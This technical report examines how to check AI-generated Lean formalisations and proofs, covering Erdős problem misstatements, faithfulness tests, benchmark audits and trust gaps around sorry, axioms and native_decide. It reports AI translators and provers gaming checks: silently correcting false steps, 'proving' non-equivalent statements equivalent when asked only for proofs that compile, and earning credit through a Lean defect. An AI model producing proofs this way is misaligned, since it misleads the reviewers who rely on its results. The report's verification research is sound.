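In late November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle to work overnight on several open Erdős problems. The next morning he found an email reporting that it had solved Problem 124, which concerns writing large integers as sums of powers of given bases.

The Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures and contained an unintended hypothesis, introduced by a translation error. This was harmless because Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis. The bigger problem was in the source. Erdős published the conjecture with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li in 1996, but left out a condition when he restated it alone in two collections that appeared in 1997. Aristotle proved the 1997 version, which, without that condition, follows fairly easily from a known result called Brown's criterion.

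In a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But this was the easier of two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one from 1996. A challenge file would not have prevented the confusion, because its author would have copied the same published question into it.

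The 1997 version may not have been a mistake. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have had the harder problem in mind and miswritten it, but he called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote in 1997 without realising how easy the problem was. The claim that AI solved Erdős Problem 124 was true only of the 1997 version.

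### Erdős Problem 728

Problem 124 had a clear statement in an earlier paper, but Problem 728 had no satisfactory statement anywhere. It asks how large a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős required a and b to be larger than εn, for a positive constant ε, and asked whether a + b − n can exceed C·log n.

The question has a trivial answer if read literally: a = b = n. Then a + b − n = n, so both products equal n!·n! and the first divides the second. If ε is below 1, both a and b are larger than εn, and for large n the gap n is far bigger than C·log n. Erdős almost certainly did not want this answer. The mathematician Terence Tao called the problem misformulated and wrote that the website's community had reconstructed its intended spirit only in the preceding few months.

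*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure it was the intended one. Participants in the Erdős Problems website's forum discussed the wording and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the reading the forum had chosen. Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on 6 January, and the forum accepted the problem as solved.

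The accepted theorem excludes the trivial solution by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. It also places the gap between C₁·log n and C₂·log n, for any chosen constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, and gives infinitely many examples.

Lean had accepted both proofs. The first counted as partial only because of what people decided the question was.

### Whether there is always an intended statement

A reviewer can check the formal statement of a competition problem against the official text and solution. If a theorem has a proof on paper, that proof helps settle what the statement must mean, since a wrong definition will often break one of its steps. An open question has no solution or proof to consult, and the person who posed it may be dead or may never have considered the troublesome case. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each unclear question from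 Erdős.

The original intention behind a problem may rule out some readings without selecting one. Erdős presumably didn't want a = b = n as an answer to Problem 728, so the question needs some upper limit, but we can't infer which one from that. Someone had to choose it, and another choice might have been just as reasonable.

Mohammad and Sheikh's definition allows for this. They start from the range of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a sentence, and call a candidate faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all of them. If the acceptable readings split evenly between two statements that aren't equivalent, no candidate is faithful, which seems right for an ambiguous sentence. However, like their method of comparing statements by what they imply, the definition cannot in principle tell proved theorems apart, so the trivial version of the extreme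 value theorem would count as faithful.

Choosing the intended reading after seeing a proof is risky, because people who want to announce a result can adopt whichever reading the proof settles, while anyone unimpressed can say that a version with an easy proof was never the real problem. That objection is sometimes justified. Joseph Myers, a contributor to the discussion of Problem 124, noted that one can sometimes reformulate a question to keep its intended idea while eliminating the easy argument. But an easy proof doesn't by itself show that the question was misstated, since some open problems are easy and have had little attention. For Problem 728, the forum chose its reading before the second proof existed, so nobody could have fitted the question to that proof.

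When the source remains ambiguous, it is safest to formalise each plausible reading separately and say which one the proof settles. For this reason, Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to include several formal versions of the same informal claim. A reader can then see that a proof of the 1997 version of Problem 124 leaves the 1996 version open, without deciding which one Erdős meant.

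## Testing whether a formal statement means what was intended

Every available test compares a formal statement with a substitute for what someone had in mind, because no program can compare the two directly. The substitute may be a list of known hazards, a fact that ought to follow from the statement, or a second translation of the same text.

A problem from FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems, shows how differently the tests behave. Let M be the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 and N the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that M lies strictly inside N. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M and also the number 1. Slightly adapted, the Lean version reads:

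```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5. Lean's version of N is therefore 5, 10, 17 and so on. It lacks 2, which belongs to M, so the statement is false.

### Static checkers and counterexample search

A static checker scans a statement for patterns that often go wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a set of them for their audit, for problems such as subtraction of natural numbers, division by zero, square roots of negative numbers and unused variables. For the natural-number expression `b^2 - 4 * b`, the checker tries to prove from the assumptions that 4b ≤ b², the condition under which the subtraction has its ordinary meaning. If the proof attempt fails, it reports the expression. It should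 report this one, since the condition is false for b = 1, 2 and 3.

Some reports are false alarms, because the condition may hold for a reason that the tactics can't find. Of 55 reports from ProverBench, a set of textbook and competition problems, the team judged 42 to be valid and 13 to be false alarms. A static checker also finds only the hazards that someone has listed, and none of the three faulty versions of the extreme value theorem in the previous section contains a listed hazard.

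Counterexample search tries to refute the statement. The audit's version evaluates statements that Lean can decide by computation and runs through small sets of values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. A counterexample proves the statement false, as the number 2 does for the FormalMath problem. A failed search is much less conclusive, and the method cannot catch a statement that is true but too weak, because such a statement has no counterexample.

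CombiBench's version of a 1991 olympiad problem had two errors, one that made the statement false and one that made it too easy. The problem gives 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version let the points coincide, so placing them all on one spot gives a single red point and disproves the statement. That version also paired each point with itself, which turned the original points red too. Correcting only the first error would have left a statement that was true but slightly too easy, since 997 distinct points would then always give at least 1,993 red ones, and no counterexample could have exposed the remaining error. The current version corrects both.

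### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 released variants of five benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 include a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
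| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The audit warns against dividing the findings by the problems and concluding that 47% of the statements are wrong. It counts copies separately, so a problem in miniF2F can appear seven times, and two of those seven variants contain the same Lean statements in different splits. Many findings are harmless, and one statement can trigger several checkers, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems.

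The certified findings don't give an error rate either. Half of them (199) are axioms declared in ProverBench, which a prover could exploit but which don't show that anyone mistranslated a problem. More importantly, the checkers miss most errors. *Ground False*, an audit that combined proof attempts in Lean with a model judge and human review, examined 367 statements from ProofNet, a set of university exercises. It found 104 false and another 100 unfaithful but not false, 56% in all. The static checkers had certified only five findings in the original ProofNet. The two audits may have used different releases, but that could hardly explain such a gap. *Ground False* also applied its method to six other benchmarks, where the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, so the rate for one collection is a poor guide to the rate for another.

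Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's reported score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems that certified defects had made unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the defects had lowered their scores. Weakened statements raise scores, as when the provers' pass rates fell after the team moved from ProofNet to a corrected version. Both effects can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

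### Proving expected consequences and special cases

A reviewer who knows the subject can list facts that should follow from a correct statement and try to prove them. The published solution to the FormalMath problem mentions that 1 belongs to N. This is false in the Lean version, because truncated subtraction makes every element of N at least 5. Special cases are particularly useful for testing definitions. Trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have immediately exposed the faulty definition of polynomial growth in the previous section.

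With a theorem, the consequence has to come from the statement and not from the library, which may contain the consequence already. For the extreme value theorem, suppose that every value of a continuous function on [0, 1] is below 5. Then some number below 5 is an upper bound for all of them:

```
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1))
    (h : ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, f y < 5) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, c < 5 ∧ ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, f y ≤ c := by
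  obtain ⟨x, hx, hmax⟩ := evt 0 1 (by norm_num) f hf
  exact ⟨f x, h x hx, hmax⟩
```

The faithful version, `evt`, gives a point x where f is largest, and f(x) is the bound we need. The weaker version says only that f has some upper bound M, which could be 7, so the same short derivation fails. The failure points to the missing claim that f attains a maximum.

Mohammad and Sheikh automate this idea. A program makes four wrong copies of the original sentence, each with a different kind of error, such as swapped quantifiers or missing assumptions. A language model then proposes claims, called probes, that follow from the original but not from a wrong copy, or the other way round. The system translates the probes into Lean and tries to derive each one from the candidate statement. The candidate's score is the weighted share of probes that give the expected result. The system accepts candidates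 that score at least 0.93, rejects those that score below 0.78, and sends the rest to a person.

The evaluation used more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements. With each method set to wrongly flag about 3% of faithful statements, the probes detected 89.6% of the unfaithful ones. A model judge detected 63.3%, translation back into English detected 58.9%, and checking whether the statement was provable detected 41.2%. The probes did worst on changes of type, detecting 66% of them.

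These figures overstate how well the method works, because a program created the test set's errors by making the same kinds of changes that the probes target. A separate set of 384 statements written by an AI translator is a fairer test. On this set, the probes' agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model judge's agreement with experts was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

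A pass under Mohammad and Sheikh's method shows only that the probes found nothing wrong, though they describe the method as certifying faithfulness. In one of their examples, the Lean version of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. This version passed the probes, and they treat the change as a matter of convention that a separate check on types can flag. But the monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b has a trivial kernel, since only (0, 0) goes to 0, but it is not injective, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1.

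### Proving equivalence with a second formalisation

Two people can translate the same text independently and then try to prove their statements equivalent. Any two proved theorems imply each other, so the equivalence proof must use only part of the library. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Lean can prove "5 is prime" equivalent to "√2 is irrational" by proving each separately.

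An older test, BEq, restricts the proof search. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of it. The program assumes statement A without proof, asks Lean's search tactic `exact?` to prove statement B, and checks that the proof uses A. It then repeats the process with A and B swapped. Li and colleagues found that restricted searches of this kind can still prove B from library facts, and that the appearance of A's name in a proof doesn't show that the proof depends on A.

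Their own test, SemantEq, allows only predefined kinds of steps between the two statements. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement using an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, change the variables, or weaken the statement in a simple way (such as dropping one of two claims). The test requires a chain of such steps in each direction, and a program checks whether the finished proof term uses only these steps.

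Li and colleagues used test pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 translations that people had labelled as faithful or not, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). On the 1,303 usable test pairs, SemantEq recognised 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted none that differed in meaning. BEq+, an improved form of BEq, recognised 61.8% and wrongly accepted ten. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq none. Li and colleagues had relabelled 102 test pairs as non-equivalent, most of them after their own programs failed to accept them. This raised the share of equivalent pairs that SemantEq recognised, which is 51.4% under the original labels. SemantEq made no false acceptances under the original labels either.

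They also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the equivalence proofs. When the prompt asked only for proofs that compile, the model proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. A report that "Lean has proved the two versions equivalent" is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked how the proof works. SemantEq's audit of the proof terms accepted proofs for none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs.

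A failed test doesn't show that two statements differ, since the search may have missed a proof that they are equivalent. A successful test shows only that the candidate matches the reference. If the reference contains a mistake, a candidate with the same mistake passes and a correct one fails. *Ground False* shows that this is a practical concern for ProofNet. A second translation also can't reveal an error in the source, such as the missing condition in Erdős Problem 124.

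### Translating back into ordinary language

In back-translation, a person or model who hasn't seen the original text describes the Lean statement in ordinary language, and someone compares the description with the original. This lets a mathematician who can't read Lean help with the review, and it can reveal that the Lean statement omits a condition or half of the question.

Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language works badly for errors that come from Lean's conventions, because the translation repeats the notation without showing how Lean interprets it. The natural description of N in the FormalMath problem is "all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive b", which matches the source exactly. A translator may also recognise a famous theorem from its name and write down the textbook version. Removing names and comments first reduces that risk, as does asking what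 each operation returns in extreme cases. The contradictory statement about Fresnel integrals in the section on vacuity also passed this kind of check.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* adds a further step. Its system formalises a text, translates the result back, formalises that description again, and uses a formal tool to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, it tries to work out which translation step failed and repairs that step. The method needs no trusted reference, and the paper tries it on two Texas statutes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife. But the two versions can also agree because both contain the same mistake. For example, "b² − 4b + 5" could easily be formalised as the same faulty Lean both times.

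### Asking a language model to judge

A reviewer can also show a model the original text and the Lean statement and ask whether the two agree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking separately about six kinds of error for each problem (552 questions in total). GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning flagged 91% of the errors present (recall 0.91), but only 24% of its flags were correct (precision 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly higher precision (0.30) and slightly lower recall (0.87).

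A reviewer facing 100 flags from GPT-5.2 under these conditions should expect about 24 real errors and 76 false alarms. Given the model's recall, about two more real errors would go unflagged. Together with the model's accuracy of 54.6%, these figures imply roughly 84 real errors among the 552 questions and about 320 flags, so the model flagged about half of the questions that had no error. The model is much better at clearing statements than at identifying faulty ones, since a flag raises the chance of a real error only from about 15% to 24%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 3%.

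Checking some of the 76 false alarms would still be useful, because the test counted a flag as wrong even if the statement had a different kind of error from the one in question, and the problems came from sources with many known errors. The flags would be less reliable in a collection with fewer errors. If only one question in 100 concerned a real error and the model otherwise behaved the same, fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be correct.

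GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both did badly at detecting what the audit calls formalisation errors, where the translation misrepresents the logic, for instance through contradictory premises or a wrong connective. They scored 0.15 and 0.18 on these errors, on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. They scored 0.48 and 0.51 on missing or incorrect conditions, and 0.54 and 0.57 on wrong definitions. Models seem better at detecting that something is absent than at working out what a formula implies. The audit recommends using models as a first screen, with people making the final decision.

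An older AI judge's rejections can become less informative when the translator improves. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 227 textbook statements. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Both judges are now well behind the strongest models. For a translation agent built on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 rejections as real errors. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled. A review by newer models classified only four of those 54 as real errors.

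Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% of the translations are unfaithful, 8% of the same judge's rejections are real errors.

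### What happens to a false claim

The tests so far mostly start from a correct text, but someone who formalises an argument to find out whether it is right needs a translation that preserves its mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI translators do this. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 subtly change each step to make it invalid. Three models judged on average that 97.8% of the changes had worked, and human checks of a sample largely agreed. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an AI prover tried to prove each translation and its negation.

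The benchmark distinguishes three failures:

- **Error induction:** a valid step becomes a false Lean statement. One system left out the condition that a, b and c were roots of a particular equation, and the resulting identity was false.
- **Silent correction:** an invalid step becomes a true Lean statement. Given the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118, one system wrote a theorem with the correct answer, 108.
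- **Semantic drift:** the translation is true or false as it should be, but means something else.

Silent correction can make a false step provable without fixing the mistake. One altered step assumed 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x and concluded that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The translator Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the false equation among the assumptions and then stated it as the conclusion.

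All four specialised translators silently corrected mistakes at high rates. Goedel, one of the four, was the best at keeping valid steps valid, but it had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models silently corrected mistakes much less often, though their prompt explicitly told them not to, which may account for part of the difference. A reviewer can use the same method by giving a translator a deliberately false version of the claim and checking whether the result is still provable.

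The benchmark gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness. The prover was small and made two attempts at each statement, so it will have missed some failures. The method also can't detect semantic drift. For example, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggests how common such drift can be. It examined 314 Lean statements that a system had proved in order to check answers to mathematical problems. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only an estimated 43% were faithful. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was merely that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The 43% estimate is rough because it is based on 45 examples checked by one person.

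### Whether a judge repeats the translator's misreading

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that model judges can catch most translation errors even when one judge is the model that did the translating, though that model may misread a sentence the same way both times. GPT-5.2 ran their translation agent and was also one of the two judges. The judges rejected 67 of the agent's 198 compiling translations, most of them rightly. An expert checked 70 of the 131 accepted translations and found three wrong. If that rate holds for all 131, about six errors got through and the judges caught roughly nine errors in ten, though the sample is small and the true figure could be below eight in ten. One likely reason they caught so many is that many of the errors came from revision rather than misreading. The agent kept revising its Lean until it compiled, and some revisions changed the meaning, which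 a fresh comparison with the source can reveal.

There is better support for a weaker form of the objection, that agreement among several models is not much stronger evidence than one model's judgment. Across all the systems tested, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding a second judge changed very little. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that this is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors. Repeated attempts by one model are even less independent. Wu and colleagues had one translator produce 16 versions of each problem and picked one from the largest group of equivalent versions. This raised agreement with the human reference from 35.1% to 45.9% on a selection of FormalMath problems. The selected version still failed to match the reference more than half the time, though BEq's strictness accounts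 for some of those failures.

Shared expectations can mislead both people and models. One of the textbook statements is that a nonempty set of invertible matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version omitted the requirement that the matrices be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

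Using a judge from a different developer and hiding the translator's explanations from it should help somewhat. Asking the judge for something Lean can check, such as a counterexample or a consequence that fails, helps more. Once someone has proposed the zero matrix, Lean can confirm that it refutes the statement, regardless of any model's judgment. But someone still has to think of the counterexample, and a misreading shared by the translator and the judge may prevent that.

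## What a proof rests on: placeholders, added axioms, compiled computation and altered definitions

After accepting a formal statement, a reviewer must still establish that the submitted file proves that exact statement (premise 2 of the assurance argument) and that the proof uses only acceptable assumptions (premise 3). Lean can check much of this automatically, but each check covers less than a reader might assume from the output.

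### Placeholders

People rarely write a long Lean proof from top to bottom. They state the intermediate steps, put `sorry` where a proof is missing, and fill the gaps later. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof and shows a warning on the theorem that contains it. Theorems that use the unfinished one get no warning:

```
theorem step (a b : Nat) : a * b = b * a := sorry
theorem result : 2 * 3 = 3 * 2 := step 2 3
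```

The proof of `result` is complete if `step` is assumed, so the editor shows blue ticks beside it even though the file doesn't prove `step`. In a project with thousands of theorems, the unproved step may be in a file the reviewer never opens.

In the output of `#print axioms`, a `sorry` anywhere in a theorem's dependencies shows up as the axiom `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. Here is the output for four theorems:

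```
'test' does not depend on any axioms
'double_neg_elim' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
'two_eq_five' depends on axioms: [false_is_true]
```

The first theorem is the small example from the start of the report, and its listing is clean. The second, from The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, states that "not not P" is the same proposition as P. Its listing is also clean, because the three names in brackets are Lean's standard axioms. The third theorem's proof is incomplete. The fourth is another example from the manual, in which the author declares an axiom `false_is_true` that asserts `False` and derives 2 = 5 from it.

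A library's maintainers can also use the `#guard_msgs` command to record the expected list of axioms in the file. Lean then reports an error if an update to another library brings in a new axiom.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined the released proofs of three AI provers. They found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, each followed by the placeholder `sorry`. These files give outsiders no proofs to check, though they don't show that the prover failed on those problems.

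A benchmark problem stated with `sorry` becomes a theorem that later code can cite, so a prover could "solve" the problem by citing it. The axiom listing would reveal this, but a harness that looks only for error messages would miss it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that a statement is well-formed without letting other proofs use it.

### Added axioms

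Declaring an axiom takes one line, and Lean cannot check that the axiom is true or consistent with the axioms already in use. Even an axiom that looks reasonable can be false or contradict the others.

The manual gives an example from the theory of programming languages. Suppose a function f rearranges or drops items in a list and works for items of every type. In many languages such a function cannot inspect the items, so applying an operation g to each item before f gives the same result as applying it after f. Programmers rely on this principle, and someone might reasonably add it to Lean as an axiom. But it contradicts Lean's standard axioms, which allow a function to test whether two types are equal. Let f return the empty list if the items are natural numbers and leave any other list unchanged. Let g turn an item of some other type into the number 42. Applying g first gives a list of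 numbers, which f empties. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then turns it into a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, which is a contradiction from which a user can prove anything.

An added axiom can be acceptable. Mathematicians often prove results that depend on an unproved conjecture, and such results are useful as long as readers know about the condition. Stating the conjecture as an assumption in the theorem is better than adding it as an axiom. The logical content is the same, but anyone who reads the theorem statement sees the assumption, whereas an axiom appears only in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

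### Native evaluation

Some proofs consist largely of computation. To prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, Lean's kernel can work through the sum using the definitions of lists and addition. This is reliable but slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. This can be several orders of magnitude faster.

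Native evaluation enlarges the trusted base to include Lean's compiler, the C compiler behind it, and every hand-written function replacement that the program runs. Annotations such as `implemented_by` and `extern` attach a faster implementation to a function. The kernel uses the function's logical definition, while the compiled program runs the replacement, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. In *A better Lean checker*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss pointed out that Lean contains hundreds of these annotations and thought it very unlikely that all of them are correct. Users can also add their own. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) concluded that anyone who accepts native evaluation is trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler.

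Lean 4.29 changed how native evaluation appears in the axiom listing. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, shows the same theorem before and after the change:

```
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

Under the old system, the kernel called the compiler whenever it checked the proof, and two general axioms recorded the dependence. External checkers could not check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Now the tactic runs the computation once and adds an axiom for that particular result. The listing shows how many computations a proof relies on, and a reviewer can jump in the editor from an axiom's name to the tactic that added it. Carneiro's objection still applies, because the new axiom identifies the result but not the replacement functions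 that produced it.

The change also broke older review scripts that search for `Lean.trustCompiler`. They find nothing in an axiom listing from Lean 4.29 or later, even if the proof uses native evaluation throughout. A script that accepts only the three standard axioms and flags everything else for review is safer.

### A compiled function that disagreed with its definition

In September 2026, a security company used a faulty library function to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that displayed blue ticks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the cause. The function extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, its logical definition returned the empty string, but its compiled version returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while native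 evaluation proved that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly, given the axiom it received. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, so a reviewer who ran it would have known that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the function's memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor fixed the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix is in 4.34.0-rc1.

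Similar faults had appeared before. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) describes a function for combining the items of an array, whose compiled version gave a different answer if the user specified an end point beyond the end of the array. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reports that the compiler itself turned the largest 64-bit number into 1. That makes three public cases in about a year. All involve extreme inputs that an ordinary calculation is unlikely to reach, but that a prover trying many variants could.

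### When native evaluation is reasonable

According to Lean's reference manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside well-designed tactics, because the code they run is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it. The manual's example is `bv_decide`, which settles statements about binary numbers of fixed length. An outside solver produces a certificate and compiled Lean code checks it, so the user needs to trust the compiled checking code but not the solver. Certificates can be hundreds of megabytes or larger, which would be hard for the kernel to process.

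AI provers mostly use native evaluation for much smaller jobs, such as checking the first few cases of an induction. Yang and colleagues found it in 11 of 197 miniF2F proofs by Kimina-Prover-72B and in none of 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, the forum contributor GasStationManager (2025) assumed that most such uses were harmless but wanted evidence, and had an AI agent replace each one with a proof that the kernel could check. The agent eventually succeeded on every proof tried, including Aristotle's solutions to 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

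Some participants in that discussion would like Lean to trust native evaluation fully one day, since the kernel will never be as fast as compiled code. Mirek Olšák suggested proving the compiler correct. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, replied that the team would have to repair the proofs whenever it changed the compiler, and thought a separate, trusted evaluation engine would be more realistic. Until something like that exists, a reviewer of an AI-generated proof can reasonably refuse native evaluation for small computations, where it is easy to replace. Mathlib refuses it altogether. For a computation that only compiled code can handle, the reviewer should at least confirm that the submitter supplied none of the code that runs.

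### The `apply?` defect

The axiom listing is informative only if the theorem exists, and in older versions of Lean a file could appear to prove a theorem that Lean had never recorded.

The tactic `apply?` searches the library for results that fit the current goal and suggests them. When it does not finish the proof, it leaves a `sorry`, and Lean should then warn the user. *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) explains how Lean 4.9.0 lost this warning. When Lean inserts a `sorry` after an error, rather than a person writing it, Lean suppresses further error messages that mention it, because the original error should already have been reported. `apply?` marked its placeholder as the inserted kind without reporting anything. If the proof also contained a certain error about universe levels (labels that track the sizes of types), Lean suppressed that message as well. The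 error still made Lean stop before it added the theorem to its records. The user saw no error or warning, and could discover that the theorem was missing only by checking for it.

Zhu found this while examining output from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover whose developers had used Lean 4.9.0. According to *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), at least three of its credited proofs depended on the defect, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a set of problems from a North American university competition. In one of the Putnam problems, an n × n table of 1s and −1s has mutually orthogonal rows, and the task is to show that any a × b block of 1s in it satisfies ab ≤ n. The model restated both sides as another kind of number and called `apply?` on the resulting inequality, which still contained the entire problem.

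Several standard checks would have missed this. The project built successfully even with warnings treated as errors. The replay tool lean4checker found nothing wrong because it had no theorem to replay. `#print axioms` would have caught it with an error that no such theorem existed, rather than by listing `sorryAx`. Rob Lewis's tool for grading students' homework also caught it, because it looks for each assigned theorem in the submission.

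Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classified the defect as a user interface fault. No other proof could use the missing theorem, so the kernel never accepted anything false. The form that DeepSeek's model used disappeared in Lean 4.13, and Lean 4.20 fixed a remaining variant. Rute estimated that the defect changed DeepSeek's miniF2F score by less than a percentage point. A later audit by Yang and colleagues passed all 438 released miniF2F proofs, so either DeepSeek had replaced the bad one by then or the audit missed it.

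### Altered definitions

A file can have a clean axiom listing, a real theorem and a valid proof, and still mislead anyone who reads its statement.

The symbol `+` has no fixed meaning in Lean, because adding integers and adding matrices are different operations. Lean looks up the meaning for each type in a declaration called an instance, and any file can declare a new one. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute describes a file that declares that `+` on natural numbers means multiplication. The file can then prove `1 + 0 = 0`, because 1 × 0 is 0. The theorem passes an ordinary build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and a reviewer who displays the theorem in Lean still sees `1 + 0 = 0`.

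Lean had already replaced the symbol with the operation it stood for, so the kernel received a statement about multiplication and checked a correct proof of it. The axiom listing is clean because a definition is not an axiom. This can also happen by accident. If an author declares a new ordering on a type that already has one, a later theorem about `<` may concern the wrong ordering.

Reading more of the proof does not help, because the proof itself is valid. Some external checkers can display the statement without notation, which shows the reviewer which operation each symbol stands for. The reviewer can also compare the statement, and every definition it depends on, with a version that the submitter could not change.

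### The scale of checks

Each check on the Lean manual's scale adds to the protection of the ones above it in the table.

| Check | What it newly excludes | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | Unfinished proof of this theorem; accidental errors in tactics | The statement; everything the theorem depends on, including its axioms |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` in any dependency; unwanted axioms; unnoticed native evaluation | The statement; the honesty of the file and its imports |
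| Replay with lean4checker | Theorems that code added without the kernel's approval; errors in how Lean keeps its records | The statement; the format of the stored files; the machine that built them |
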